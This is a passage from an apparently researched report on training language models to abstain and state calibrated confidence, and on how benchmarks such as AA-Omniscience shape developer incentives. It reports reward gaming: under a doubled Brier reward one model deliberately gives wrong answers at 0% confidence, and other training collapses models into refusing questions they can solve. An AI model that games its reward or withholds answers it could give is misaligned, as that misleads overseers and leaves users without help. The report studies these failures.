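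The Qwen model behaved better, but it gained less than the drop in errors suggests. Before training, when offered the "I don't know" option, it got 65.4% right and 27.3% wrong. Training with a reward of 0.3 for abstaining lowered both figures by 17 points, so the net score (right minus wrong) stayed at 0.38. This kind of training helps only where a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good. The test set had only about 100 questions, so these percentages could each be off by several points.

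Jha and colleagues had a different problem with open-ended mathematics. Granite almost never abstained before training, so the algorithm had almost no abstentions to reward, and after training the model still never abstained. When they first fine-tuned it on examples in which "I don't know" replaced a random 30% of the answers, its abstention rate rose to 39%, but only 35% of its answers were right, compared with 66% without this step.

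Training can also fail in the opposite way, by making the model abstain too much. *KARL* (2026) reports that this happened early in training with a fixed reward of 1 for correct answers, 0 for abstentions and −1 for errors, and that the model did not recover. Early on, many groups of responses contain only errors and abstentions, and the algorithm makes abstaining more likely in every such group.

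Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) explain why such a model gets stuck in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*. If a model answers with probability a, the push from the reward is proportional to a(1 − a), which is 0.25 when a is 50% and about 0.01 when a is 1%. Developers often add a penalty for drifting away from the original model, but Che and colleagues show that the pull from this penalty shrinks by the same factor.

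The slide into abstaining begins when answering every question loses points on average and the model has one general tendency to answer that affects all questions. Training then lowers that tendency, even on questions the model can solve. The average reward rises from below zero towards zero, so the training curve looks like progress. In one test, a 1.5-billion-parameter model took fewer than ten training steps to stop answering questions it could still solve.

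They also found that the usual rescaling of rewards within a group can erase the effect of the penalty size a developer chose. Suppose seven of eight responses abstain and one answers. After rescaling, the answer gets +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whether the original penalty was 1 point or 9. A penalty of 4.5 should teach a model to answer only above 82% confidence, but here it teaches a threshold of 50%.

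Che and colleagues prove the collapse for simplified models and acknowledge that the proof does not cover ordinary language models. In their one run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the model eventually began answering again. The evidence therefore shows that collapse is a real risk but not that it is inevitable.

Other researchers keep the three levels but vary the reward for abstaining. For models that search the web, *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) estimates the model's chance of success on each question and gives a larger reward for abstaining when that chance is low. It also subtracts a penalty, adjusted during training, to prevent collapse. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the reward using the model's several attempts at each question. This method beat a fixed three-level reward on only 17 of 31 sets of abstention questions, but it did not lose accuracy.

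Che and colleagues recommend requiring an answer and a confidence every time, training with a proper scoring rule plus a correctness reward, and applying the confidence threshold only when the model is in use. In their experiments, this simultaneously raised accuracy, calibration and the share of questions answered. Damani and colleagues' Brier reward fits the recommended training method.

### Which rewards hold up

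The July 2026 study *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* compared many reward functions under the same conditions. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct after training with each of five of them. DeepMath is a set of mathematics problems, and the hard HotpotQA questions are given without some of the paragraphs needed to answer them.

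| Reward | DeepMath, easy | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 53.1% | 62.7% | 21.0% |
| Brier only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness and Brier | 51.1% | 63.2% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and double Brier | 0.0% | 53.0% | 9.6% |
| Penalties averaged over thresholds | 33.1% | 61.1% | 19.2% |

Training on correctness plus a single Brier score kept accuracy within about two points of correctness-only training. Training on the Brier score alone destroyed accuracy, as the arithmetic predicts. If the Brier term is doubled, the average reward for an accurate forecast is 2p² − p, which is negative whenever p is below 50%. The model then scores higher by deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence. It gave up more often on hard HotpotQA questions than on easy ones, and it gave up entirely on DeepMath. The same reward did no visible harm on a third set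 of mathematics problems, so a developer could miss the flaw in a trial run.

At any single threshold t, penalising errors by t/(1 − t) ranks models exactly as crediting abstentions with t does, but the two methods give different rewards when averaged over all thresholds. The penalty version, shown in the last row, gives q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, so an error stated with 99% confidence loses 3.6 points, compared with 0.98 under the Brier reward. It is still a proper scoring rule and in theory should not reduce accuracy, but accuracy on easy DeepMath problems was 20 points lower than when training rewarded correctness alone. A benchmark that developers might train on would therefore be safer if it credited abstentions instead of penalising errors.

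The study also found that the reward formula influences whether the remaining error is overconfidence or underconfidence. Training that rewarded only correctness left models the most overconfident, while rewards that penalise confident errors more heavily moved them towards underconfidence. The single Brier score, which treats overconfidence and underconfidence alike, produced good calibration.

In *RL-ARC* (October 2026), Lee and Lee independently tested the Brier reward against their own method, RL-ARC, which also has the model rate its confidence in its reasoning. They trained three models on mathematics and tested them on six sets of mathematics problems and six sets of other questions.

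| Model | Training reward | Mathematics accuracy | Mathematics calibration error | Other accuracy | Other calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 41.2% | 0.54 | 43.5% | 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Correctness only | 56.9% | 0.40 | 47.6% | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Correctness and Brier | 54.8% | 0.22 | 46.0% | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RL-ARC | 56.5% | 0.18 | 47.3% | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 55.6% | 0.42 | 51.4% | 0.34 |
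| Qwen3-8B | Correctness only | 66.6% | 0.32 | 47.2% | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-8B | Correctness and Brier | 66.0% | 0.16 | 51.0% | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-8B | RL-ARC | 66.1% | 0.15 | 51.6% | 0.17 |
| Llama-8B (distilled) | None | 33.2% | 0.63 | 46.0% | 0.44 |
| Llama-8B (distilled) | Correctness only | 59.5% | 0.35 | 40.5% | 0.53 |
| Llama-8B (distilled) | Correctness and Brier | 52.1% | 0.29 | 42.1% | 0.28 |
| Llama-8B (distilled) | RL-ARC | 56.7% | 0.25 | 43.3% | 0.19 |

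The results support the central finding of Damani and colleagues that the Brier reward gives better calibration than the correctness reward. This was true for all three models, on mathematics and on other questions. The version of behaviourally calibrated training that Lee and Lee tested, which combines confidence figures from throughout the reasoning, also lowered calibration error in both Qwen models. In Qwen3-8B, however, it transferred less well to other questions than the simpler Brier reward, with an error of 0.31 against 0.22.

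Accuracy losses varied more than Damani's results would suggest. On mathematics, accuracy fell by about 2 points for Qwen2.5-7B, less than 1 for Qwen3-8B and more than 7 for the Llama model. The models also improved less at telling right answers from wrong ones. After training with the Brier reward, Qwen2.5-7B's AUROC on other questions was 0.54, barely better than chance, so nearly all of its improvement in calibration came from stating lower confidence overall.

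RL-ARC did better than the plain Brier reward in every row, although developers tend to tune a new method more carefully than its rivals. RL-ARC adds one penalty when confidence in the reasoning differs from confidence that the answer is right, and another for confidence in reasoning that led to a wrong answer. If both penalties have a weight of 1, a model with a 60% chance of being right maximises its expected reward by reporting about 48%, so the combined reward is not a proper scoring rule. This bias doesn't seem to explain the gains, because the second penalty alone leaves the best report at 60% and gave Qwen2.5-7B a calibration error of 0.15 on other questions, compared with 0.16 with both penalties and 0.20 with neither.

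### Models that use only a few confidence levels

Reinforcement learning can only improve on responses that the model already gives, which also limits the Brier reward. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked three open models for their confidence in their answers to mathematics problems. The models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of responses, and were almost as confident in their wrong answers as in their correct ones.

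They then trained one of these models, Qwen3-8B, with the Brier reward. Calibration error fell, but AUROC did not rise. The model shifted its answers among the few percentages it used most until its average confidence roughly matched its accuracy. After training, its accuracy on one set of problems was 39.1% lower than on an easier set, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. Wang and colleagues prove that the push towards a percentage is proportional to how often the model already states it, so a model that nearly always says 95% learns very slowly to say 30%.

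Lee and Lee used the same model and reward and found a clear rise in AUROC on mathematics, from 0.51 to 0.76. But their training problems and tests were different, and training on correctness alone raised AUROC to 0.66 in their experiment, so the two results may conflict less than they seem to.

Wang and colleagues propose a stage of supervised training before reinforcement learning. They collect 50 responses to each question and give each response a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the response's result, which is 100% if it is right and 0% if it is wrong. If 30 of the 50 are right, the right ones get a target of 80% and the wrong ones 30%, so the average target is 60%, the same as the success rate. They balance the examples so that the model practises every level of confidence, and they train it to copy the reasoning only from right answers. On 16 sets of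 questions, this improved both calibration and AUROC for five calibration rewards, while accuracy stayed similar.

A preparatory stage can also reduce accuracy. Damani and colleagues tried a short one before their mathematics training, using 500 examples with uncertainty analyses written by another model. On other subjects, calibration error fell from 0.25 to 0.18, but accuracy also fell, from 50.9% to 43.8%. They suspect the model lost some of its earlier knowledge.

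Supervised training can also replace reinforcement learning. In *ConfTuner*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) have a model answer a question, then measure the probability it gives to stating each confidence level from 0 to 100%. The loss is the average Brier score of these confidence levels, weighted by their probabilities. If the answer is wrong and the model gives a 70% probability to stating "90" and 30% to stating "50", the loss is 0.7 × 0.81 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.64. Training lowers this loss by shifting probability towards smaller numbers.

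They trained three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on HotpotQA. The last two columns are averages over four other question sets, calculated from their results.

| Model | HotpotQA calibration error before | HotpotQA calibration error after | Other sets before | Other sets after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |

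For Llama and Ministral, the method's gains are comparable to those from reinforcement learning, and it needs no repeated sampling. Qwen improved much less, so results from one model family may not hold for another. The method trains a model only to judge its answers, while the combined rewards also train it to answer.

### Beyond small models and short answers

All of these experiments used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Larger models have more knowledge and may start with better information about their own errors, which could make calibration easier to train. They might also learn to exploit a badly designed reward faster. We can't tell from the published experiments which effect would matter more.

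Every reward in this section also needs a program to decide whether an answer is right. This works for mathematics and short factual questions, but not for legal advice or essays. The program's errors distort the model's confidence. If it accepts every right answer and 10% of wrong ones, an answer with a 50% chance of being right is marked right 55% of the time, and the Brier reward trains the model to state 55%.

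Wu and colleagues moved towards longer answers by asking the model for its confidence in each part of a mathematical solution. They had no labels for the parts, so they treated the lowest confidence as the confidence in the final answer and based the reward on it. When GPT-5 judged each part, calibration error fell from 0.46 to 0.26 and AUROC rose from 0.62 to 0.79. The method assumes that a solution is as reliable as its weakest step, which is a better assumption for proofs than for biographies.

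In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to give three answers with a confidence for each. The reward was the number of correct answers minus the average Brier score. On a medical dataset where several diagnoses can fit the same symptoms, the model gave an average of 0.77 correct diagnoses per question, compared with 0.65 when a model trained to give one answer responded three times. But its first diagnosis was right only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer model. A benchmark that counts only one answer would therefore rank the new model lower, even though a doctor who wants a list of possibilities would prefer it.

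Developers could in principle intervene earlier, during pretraining, where the false statements begin. Santosh Vempala, one of Kalai's co-authors, described to IBM Think a change that would penalise "I don't know" less than a wrong prediction of the next token. He warned that researchers don't fully understand why ordinary next-token prediction works so well, so the change might reduce a model's overall performance. A mistake in pretraining would also take a long time to undo, because pretraining takes most of the training time, as it did for Olmo 3, whereas a developer who dislikes the effect of a new post-training reward can return to the same base model and try another.

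## When a published score changes what developers train

The rewards that improve calibration in small models are public, so any developer could try them on a large model and then decide whether to keep the result. A published calibration test affects that decision only if counting it puts the better-calibrated version ahead. The weight the test would need can be calculated with simple arithmetic.

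### The weight at which caution pays

Suppose a method makes a model more cautious. It turns some right answers into abstentions, which lowers accuracy by a, and some wrong answers into abstentions, which lowers the error rate by e. The developer ranks versions of the model by a weighted average of their test scores. Tests with a combined weight of w deduct one point for each error, and the others count only right answers.

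- On an accuracy test, the score changes by −a.
- On a test that penalises errors, it changes by −a + e.
- The weighted average changes by (1 − w)(−a) + w(−a + e) = we − a.

The method therefore raises the score when w is greater than a/e. The SimpleQA experiment by Kalai and colleagues gives values of a and e for their consistency check, using questions that did not state the scoring rule.

| Model | Accuracy lost (a) | Errors removed (e) | Weight needed (a/e) |
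|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.07 | 0.30 | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 30% |
| Grok 4 | 0.13 | 0.32 | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.10 | 0.19 | 53% |

These weights are illustrative and don't measure what any company does. They assume that the check would affect every test as it affected SimpleQA, that the developer cares only about the average score, and that the check costs nothing to run. They are calculated from rounded scores, so Claude's figure could be from about 20% to 40%. On these assumptions, the developer of GPT-5 would adopt the check if a quarter of its tests penalised errors, but the developer of Gemini would adopt it only if more than half did.

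A larger penalty can make up for a small weight. If an error subtracts L points, the method raises the average score when wL, the average penalty for an error across all the tests, is greater than a/e. One test in ten with a penalty of 9 gives an average penalty of 0.9, which is enough for all four models. But that test's scores would run from −9 to 1, and anyone averaging them with ordinary percentages would probably rescale them first.

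Rescaling matters even when the penalty is 1. Giving half a point for an abstention and nothing for an error ranks models in the same order as deducting a point for an error, but it halves the differences between them. When the score is averaged with accuracy tests, the weight GPT-5 needs therefore rises from 23% to 38%, and the weight Gemini needs rises from 53% to 69%. Credit for abstaining may be the safer formula to train on, but it has less influence in an average unless it is given more weight.

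Open rubrics avoid the problem. When the question stated the scoring rule, the check raised accuracy by one or two points because the system could guess when told to. This makes a negative in this model, so the check is worthwhile at any weight.

Developers can often tune how cautious a model is, instead of accepting or rejecting one fixed method. If a model behaves the same way on every test, and tests that penalise errors have weight w in the average, an answer with probability p of being right adds p − w(1 − p) to the expected average. Answering therefore raises the average whenever p exceeds w/(1 + w). This threshold is about 5% when w is 5%, and 33% when w is 50%. A test with little weight can therefore justify withholding only the guesses least likely to be right.

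This arithmetic suggests that a test will influence developers only if they look at its score and the score carries enough weight in the averages they follow. They are more likely to look at it if it is a headline result. They also need a method that removes errors without greatly reducing accuracy elsewhere or being expensive to run. Buyers have to care about errors too, because developers want sales as well as high scores.

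### Who chooses the headline number

Accuracy tests have long dominated developers' own announcements. Kalai and colleagues note that Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro included results for GPQA, MMLU, SWE-bench, Humanity's Last Exam and AIME, and that OpenAI has published results for similar tests. Most of these are among the binary-graded tests in their review or similar to them.

Developers may not quote a measure that penalises errors, even when a benchmark provides one. SimpleQA's grader separates wrong answers from unattempted questions, so anyone who runs it can calculate an error rate. Kalai and colleagues, citing Google's announcement of Gemini 3, report that developers nevertheless often use accuracy as the headline metric, which isn't what the benchmark's creators intended.

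Developers give errors more attention in system cards, the technical documents they publish about a new model's tests and risks. Kalai and colleagues take the term "net score" from Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, and they cite OpenAI's cards for o4-mini and GPT-5 for those models' error rates. Both companies therefore measure errors separately from accuracy, but these citations don't show that either has ever chosen one version of a model over another because of the result.

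The guidelines in OpenAI's Model Spec are closer to a stated target. They rank a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. Kalai and colleagues call this ranking vague, and any penalty above zero for a wrong answer is consistent with it. The consistency check is worth adopting only when the penalty for an error exceeds 0.23 points for GPT-5 or 0.53 for Gemini, so a developer could follow the ranking and still reject the check.

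### A calibration test inside a composite index

Many readers of model rankings look at one combined number, so a test that counts towards that number has more influence than one reported only on its own page. The clearest case is *AA-Omniscience*, a test of factual knowledge from Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates and ranks models. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, and its main score is the net score multiplied by 100, so it runs from −100 to 100 (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025).

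*AA-Omniscience* (2025), Artificial Analysis' launch announcement, makes the same argument about incentives as Kalai and colleagues, and says that every major evaluation dataset perpetuates hallucination. When the test launched in November 2025, it was separate from the company's Intelligence Index. The company added it to the index in January 2026 with version 4.0, which, as The Decoder reported, dropped AIME 2025, LiveCodeBench and MMLU-Pro. MMLU-Pro is one of the ten benchmarks in Kalai's review, so the update removed a test that rewards guessing when it added AA-Omniscience, which penalises it.

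For the index, Artificial Analysis uses two separate components of AA-Omniscience, accuracy and "non-hallucination", instead of the main score. Non-hallucination is 1 minus the hallucination rate, which is wrong answers as a share of all responses that were not correct. The weights below come from Artificial Analysis (2026), which announced version 4.1, and from Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

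| Index version | Introduced | Accuracy | Non-hallucination | Rest of the index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | June 2026 | 8% | 4% | 88% |
| 4.2 and 4.3 | September 2026 | 10% | 5% | 85% |
| 5.0 | October 2026 | 10% | 5% | 85% |

A 5% weight sounds negligible beside the 23% to 53% in the earlier table, but the hallucination rate moves much further than the net score does. Suppose GPT-5 gave the same responses on AA-Omniscience as on SimpleQA. Without the consistency check, 44 of every 51 responses that were not correct would be errors, a hallucination rate of 86%. With it, 14 of 58 would be errors, a rate of 24%. The index would then change as follows:

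- Non-hallucination rises by 62 points, which adds 0.05 × 62 = 3.1 points.
- Accuracy falls by 7 points, which costs 0.10 × 7 = 0.7 points.
- The index gains about 2.4 points in total.

Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were one point apart on this index in June 2026, so a gain of that size could change a model's rank. The same calculation gives gains of about 2.7 points for Gemini, 2.1 for Grok and 0.6 for Claude. Gemini, which needed the largest weight in the simple model, now gains the most. It answers so many questions correctly that only 29 in every 100 responses count towards its hallucination rate. Removing one error per 100 responses therefore lowers that rate by more than three points.

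Despite this gain, the index would fall if the check lowered GPT-5's scores on the other benchmarks by more than about 2.8 points on average. Most of those benchmarks reward attempts. Terminal-Bench, which sets programming tasks, gives credit only when a model's work passes every test. HLE-Diamond, a revised version of Humanity's Last Exam, asks each model for its confidence, but only right answers count toward the index. A developer who wants a higher index therefore has a reason to make a model cautious about facts but leave it willing to guess elsewhere.

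This split is partly deliberate. Artificial Analysis argued at launch that a model should never make up facts, but that an attempt that might fail can be useful in work such as coding. The argument is reasonable when a program's failure is easy to see, but weaker for legal or financial documents, which mix facts with other work. Artificial Analysis has tried a stricter rule on Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work outside the index, where any material hallucination reduces the score for the whole task to zero. This discourages unnecessary claims but does little to discourage guessing at a fact the task requires, because a document that leaves the fact out fails anyway.

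Dividing by the responses that were not correct also means that the most accurate models can lose index points, though very few, by answering more questions correctly. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results page gave Claude Fable 5.1 an accuracy of 67% and a main score of 43, so about 24% of its responses were wrong and 9% were abstentions or partial answers. At the September weights, the two components add 8.06 points to its index. If the model had correctly answered one more question in every 100 instead of abstaining, they would add 8.05, because its errors would make up a larger share of the responses that were not correct. If it had instead abstained on one of the questions it got wrong, they would add 8.22. A model with these results can therefore raise its index by replacing errors with abstentions, and losing a few correct answers in the process would not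 lower it.

### Methods that developers can afford

Even a heavily weighted test has no effect if developers don't know how to improve their scores. Artificial Analysis released 600 of its questions, a tenth of the original set, so that developers could test candidate models themselves. It chose questions that match the full set in topics and in how well models perform. The consistency check and the rewards for abstaining described earlier are ready-made methods for improving scores.

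The check is expensive because it takes three responses per question. The SimpleQA experiment cost $2,778.56 for four models, with and without the check. Since June 2026, Artificial Analysis has published the average cost per task alongside its index. GPT-5.5 cost $0.99 per task and Claude Opus 4.8 cost $1.78. If GPT-5.5 used the check on every task, its cost would at least double, making it more expensive than Claude Opus 4.8. Kalai and colleagues chose the check for its simplicity and note that more efficient methods exist.

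Training a model to abstain avoids most of this running cost, so it should appeal more to a developer that wants to rank well on both price and quality. Training a model with the Brier reward to state accurate percentages removes few errors unless a program withholds the doubtful answers. Without such a program, e is close to zero and the training may reduce accuracy somewhat, so the adoption rule rejects it at almost any weight. Neither AA-Omniscience component measures stated confidence, and the index does not use the confidence figures that HLE-Diamond collects. The most prominent composite index to include a hallucination test therefore gives developers a reason to train abstention but almost none to train calibrated percentages.

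### What an evaluator should keep hidden

If developers improve whatever they expect a test to measure, an evaluator can also influence them by choosing what to disclose. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Strategic Evaluation*, a paper for the NeurIPS 2026 conference, study this choice as a game with two players. The evaluator wants a model that does well on every task that matters to society, and the developer wants a high published score. Neither knows every task that matters, and the developer may know some that the evaluator doesn't. The game has three stages:

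1. The evaluator announces how it will score models and how it will choose the tasks, which may be at random.
2. The developer chooses a model.
3. The evaluator draws the tasks and publishes the score.

If the evaluator commits to a fixed list of tasks, the developer optimises for it. Truong and colleagues prove that if the evaluator is unaware of even one task, no fixed list can guarantee the best model for society. They prove this by supposing that the missing task matters enormously and that some other model does best on it. This is a worst-case result, so it shows that a gap in the list could do great harm, though a particular gap may do little.

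If the evaluator instead keeps its list of tasks secret and draws one at random, the developer's best response is to do well on average across all the tasks it thinks might come up. These can include tasks the evaluator has never heard of, because the developer doesn't know they are missing from the list. Secrecy therefore leads the developer to use its own information about tasks, which is better than the evaluator's.

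How well this works depends on how closely the developer's beliefs about the test match the true importance of each task. Truong and colleagues prove that society's loss is at most 4B times the distance between the two, where B is the largest possible difference between two models' scores on any task and the distance runs from 0 to 1. If two tasks matter equally but the developer expects them to be tested with probabilities of 70% and 30%, the distance is 0.2 and the loss is at most 0.8B. Since the loss can never exceed B, the guarantee is informative only when the distance is below 0.25.

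A score based on one task is also very noisy. Averaging k tasks divides the variance by roughly k, but the developer learns more about what the evaluator tests from each published task. For a developer that starts with accurate beliefs about what matters, Truong and colleagues bound the loss after t rounds by 4B × kt/(kt + N), where N is the total number of tasks. With 400 tasks and eight revealed each round, the bound passes B in the seventeenth round and no longer guarantees anything.

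Truong and colleagues propose that the evaluator keep correcting the test by adding tasks in neglected areas, which it finds through reports of failures in real use and audits of its own coverage. They simulated this with 400 tasks based on MMLU-Pro results, which they summarised as eight underlying skills. The evaluator initially knew only 90 tasks, covering four of the skills. Without corrections, society's loss kept growing, and it grew faster when the evaluator revealed more tasks per round. With corrections, the loss peaked and then fell. The worst combination was revealing many tasks and updating rarely, which they say many benchmarks do by default.

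The game is about which tasks a test covers, and it doesn't include abstentions or confidence levels. The advice drawn from it to withhold information is compatible with open rubrics, because evaluators can publish the scoring rule while keeping the questions private.

Artificial Analysis does something similar. For version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience, it removed the 600 published questions, dropped questions that had become too easy and added new ones. This makes memorised answers less useful. But the test still covers the same 42 topics, and Truong and colleagues distinguish between refreshing a test from the same distribution and extending it to areas it had missed. A developer could still train a model to be cautious only on short factual questions in those topics. To prevent that, an evaluator would have to penalise errors in unfamiliar kinds of task as well. Private tests are also harder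 for outsiders to audit, a drawback that Truong and colleagues acknowledge but the game leaves out.

### Users who want an answer

A common objection to benchmark reform is that developers must satisfy customers, who want answers. If people abandon an assistant that often says "I don't know", a company will make it guess, regardless of what leaderboards reward. Human raters' bias against hedged answers supports this objection.

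The strength of this pressure depends on how often users notice errors. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 point to the company and an abstention 0. An error that the user doesn't notice is also worth 1, because the user leaves satisfied, while an error that the user notices costs c points. If users notice a share u of errors, a method that loses a right answers and removes e errors pays when:

u > (1 + a/e)/(1 + c)

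With GPT-5's figures, and if a noticed error loses the company 1 point (c = 1), the consistency check benefits the company only if users notice more than 62% of errors. If a noticed error loses it 9 points, because the customer cancels a contract or sues, the threshold falls to 12%. If users dislike refusals enough that each abstention loses the company 0.2 points, the thresholds rise to 74% and 15%. These point values are invented, but they show that commercial incentives don't all favour guessing. Someone asking a chatbot for trivia rarely checks the answer, and a wrong one does the company little harm, but a law firm that finds an invented case in a court filing will hold it against the company.

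A benchmark is graded against known answers, so it catches nearly every error, including errors that customers would miss in their own use. Publishing the results tells buyers about those errors. Truong and colleagues assume that leaderboard results affect a developer's market position, investment and regulatory attention. If they are right, a published error rate can change what customers reward. It won't do so for customers who see the error rate and still prefer a confident answer, and Truong and colleagues don't measure how many there are.

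Rankings aimed at particular buyers could carry more of this information, since the harm from an error varies by profession. Artificial Analysis publishes separate indexes for fields such as law, healthcare and finance. Its *Capability Indexes Methodology* gives business knowledge, which AA-Omniscience measures, 25% of the finance and accounting index. An older Japanese edition, *能力指数の方法論*, gave 5% of that index to avoiding fabricated figures or citations. The company bases its weights on how often each capability appears in real work, not on how much damage a failure does. An invented figure in a set of accounts may be rare but do more harm than a hundred slow spreadsheets, and weights based on frequency don't account for that.

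Anthropic and OpenAI had both accepted more refusals before AA-Omniscience gave them any credit for it, which counts against the strongest form of the commercial argument. When Artificial Analysis published the test's first results in November 2025, Anthropic's models had the three lowest hallucination rates, and Claude 4.1 Opus led the main score because it abstained more readily than rivals that knew more. OpenAI had already released the small GPT-5 model that declined more than half of the SimpleQA questions. Both companies sell their models in a competitive market, but the market did not force them to make every model guess. Their reasons for accepting more refusals aren't public. They may have expected business customers to value caution, or they may have acted on their own views about safety.

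## What happened to scores after calibration was published

Two benchmarks have been public long enough to show how scores changed after publication. AA-Omniscience has deducted a point for each wrong answer since November 2025 and has counted towards a widely read index since January 2026. Humanity's Last Exam has published a calibration error beside each model's accuracy since January 2025, but its main ranking uses accuracy alone. Calibration should have improved on both benchmarks if publishing a measure is enough, and more clearly on AA-Omniscience if the measure must also affect a model's rank.

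The best net score on AA-Omniscience rose from 5 to 44 in ten months. Some developers improved mainly by releasing models that knew more, and others by releasing models that guessed less. The record doesn't show how much of either change was due to publication.

### Questions, prompt and grading

Jackson and colleagues generated the 6,000 questions with a program built on GPT-5. The program took facts from authoritative sources, wrote questions with one short, exact answer, and rewrote or discarded ambiguous ones. For instance, it rewrote "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" as a question about a Privy Council case decided in 2020. The researchers also tried the questions on models from many developers to make sure that the set was hard. Models answer without web search or other tools.

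The prompt instructs the model to give only the answer and to be clear if it doesn't know, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". This falls between an open rubric and a closed one, since it indicates that an error is worse than an abstention but not how much worse. The model therefore can't infer that the scoring favours answering above 50% confidence. Because the prompt also encourages caution, a low hallucination rate shows that a model abstains when encouraged to, and is weaker evidence of what it does when a user simply asks a question.

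A second model grades each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. For a question about the heating value of coal coke, the reference answer is 24.8 million Btu per ton. A reply of "25" is partly correct, because it is accurate but not detailed enough. If a response is "I don't know" followed by two possible answers, the grader counts it as not attempted, even if one of the two is right.

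Jackson and colleagues ran each model once, because ten repeat runs on a sample of models gave almost identical scores. The choice of questions adds more uncertainty than variation between runs does. With 6,000 questions, the standard error of a net score is at most about 1.3 points, so a difference of 10 points or more between two models is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The published hallucination rate, H, is a share of the responses that were not correct. To compare models that know different amounts, it helps to convert it to a share of all questions. If A is accuracy:

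- Share of all questions answered wrongly = H(1 − A)
- Net score: N = A − H(1 − A)

At launch, Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate, 26%, and answered 16% of the questions correctly. It gave wrong answers to 26% of the remaining 84%, or 22% of all questions, so its net score was 16 − 22 = −6. GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 81% and an accuracy of 39%, so it was wrong on 49% of all questions. Its hallucination rate was about three times Haiku's, but it made only a little more than twice as many errors.

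### A year of results

The table follows the four developers with the most prominent results, plus Z AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models. The November 2025 figures come from Jackson and colleagues, except those for Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released just after the benchmark. The Gemini 3 Pro figures come from The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

| Results from | Developer | Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score | Wrong answers, share of all questions |
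|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2025 | Anthropic | Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | −6 | 22% |
| Nov 2025 | Anthropic | Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 5 | 31% |
| Nov 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5 | 39% | 81% | −10 | 49% |
| Nov 2025 | xAI | Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 0 | 39% |
| Nov 2025 | Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 53% | 88% | 13 | 40% |
| Mar 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 46% | 61% | 14 | 33% |
| Mar 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.2 | 44% | 80% | −1 | 45% |
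| Mar 2026 | Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 50% | 33 | 22% |
| Mar 2026 | Z AI | GLM-5 | 27% | 34% | 2 | 25% |
| Apr 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 57% | 86% | 20 | 37% |
| Apr 2026 | xAI | Grok 4.20 | ≤ 32% | 17% | ≤ 20 | 12–17% |
| Sep 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 73% | 43 | 24% |
| Sep 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | ≤ 65% | ≤ 60% | 44 | ≤ 21% |
| Nov 2026 (v1.1) | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 69% | 46 | 22% |
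| Nov 2026 (v1.1) | Google | Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 11% | 54 | 5% |
| Nov 2026 (v1.1) | Google | Gemini 4 Argon | ≤ 48% | 4% | ≤ 46 | 2–4% |

The last column and several other entries are calculated from the formula, and rounding can shift them by a point or more. The upper limits come from the published top three for each measure, since a model outside the top three can't have beaten the third-place model.

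At launch, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero, so a model that declined every question would have come fourth. By September, two models scored above 40 on the original 6,000 questions, which Jackson and colleagues were still using.

GPT-5.5 shows why the hallucination rate and the net score need to be read together. In the April results from Jackson and colleagues, it had the highest accuracy of any model, 57%, and a net score of 20. These figures imply that it answered 37% of the questions wrongly and had a hallucination rate of about 86% (83% to 89%, allowing for rounding in the published figures). That is at least as high as GPT-5's rate at launch. GPT-5.5's net score was still about 30 points higher, because it guessed about as readily as GPT-5 but had fewer gaps in its knowledge.

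xAI's Grok 4.20 had the opposite profile. Its hallucination rate of 17% was the lowest in April, but its net score was no higher than 20. Its accuracy was therefore at most about 32%, compared with 41% for Grok 4 in the results published a month earlier. Grok 4.20 also made less than half as many errors as Grok 4. The scores don't show whether it knew less or declined questions it could have answered.

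Google's Gemini 4 models have the lowest rates so far, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page at the start of November 2026. Argon answered at most 4% of the questions wrongly, but left about half or more without a full answer. Carbon made slightly more errors but answered many more questions correctly, and it had the best net score. Compared with Claude Fable 5.1, Carbon gave about 9 fewer right answers and 17 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions. If a right answer earns one point, Carbon is therefore the better choice when the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.54 points, and Fable is better when it is less.

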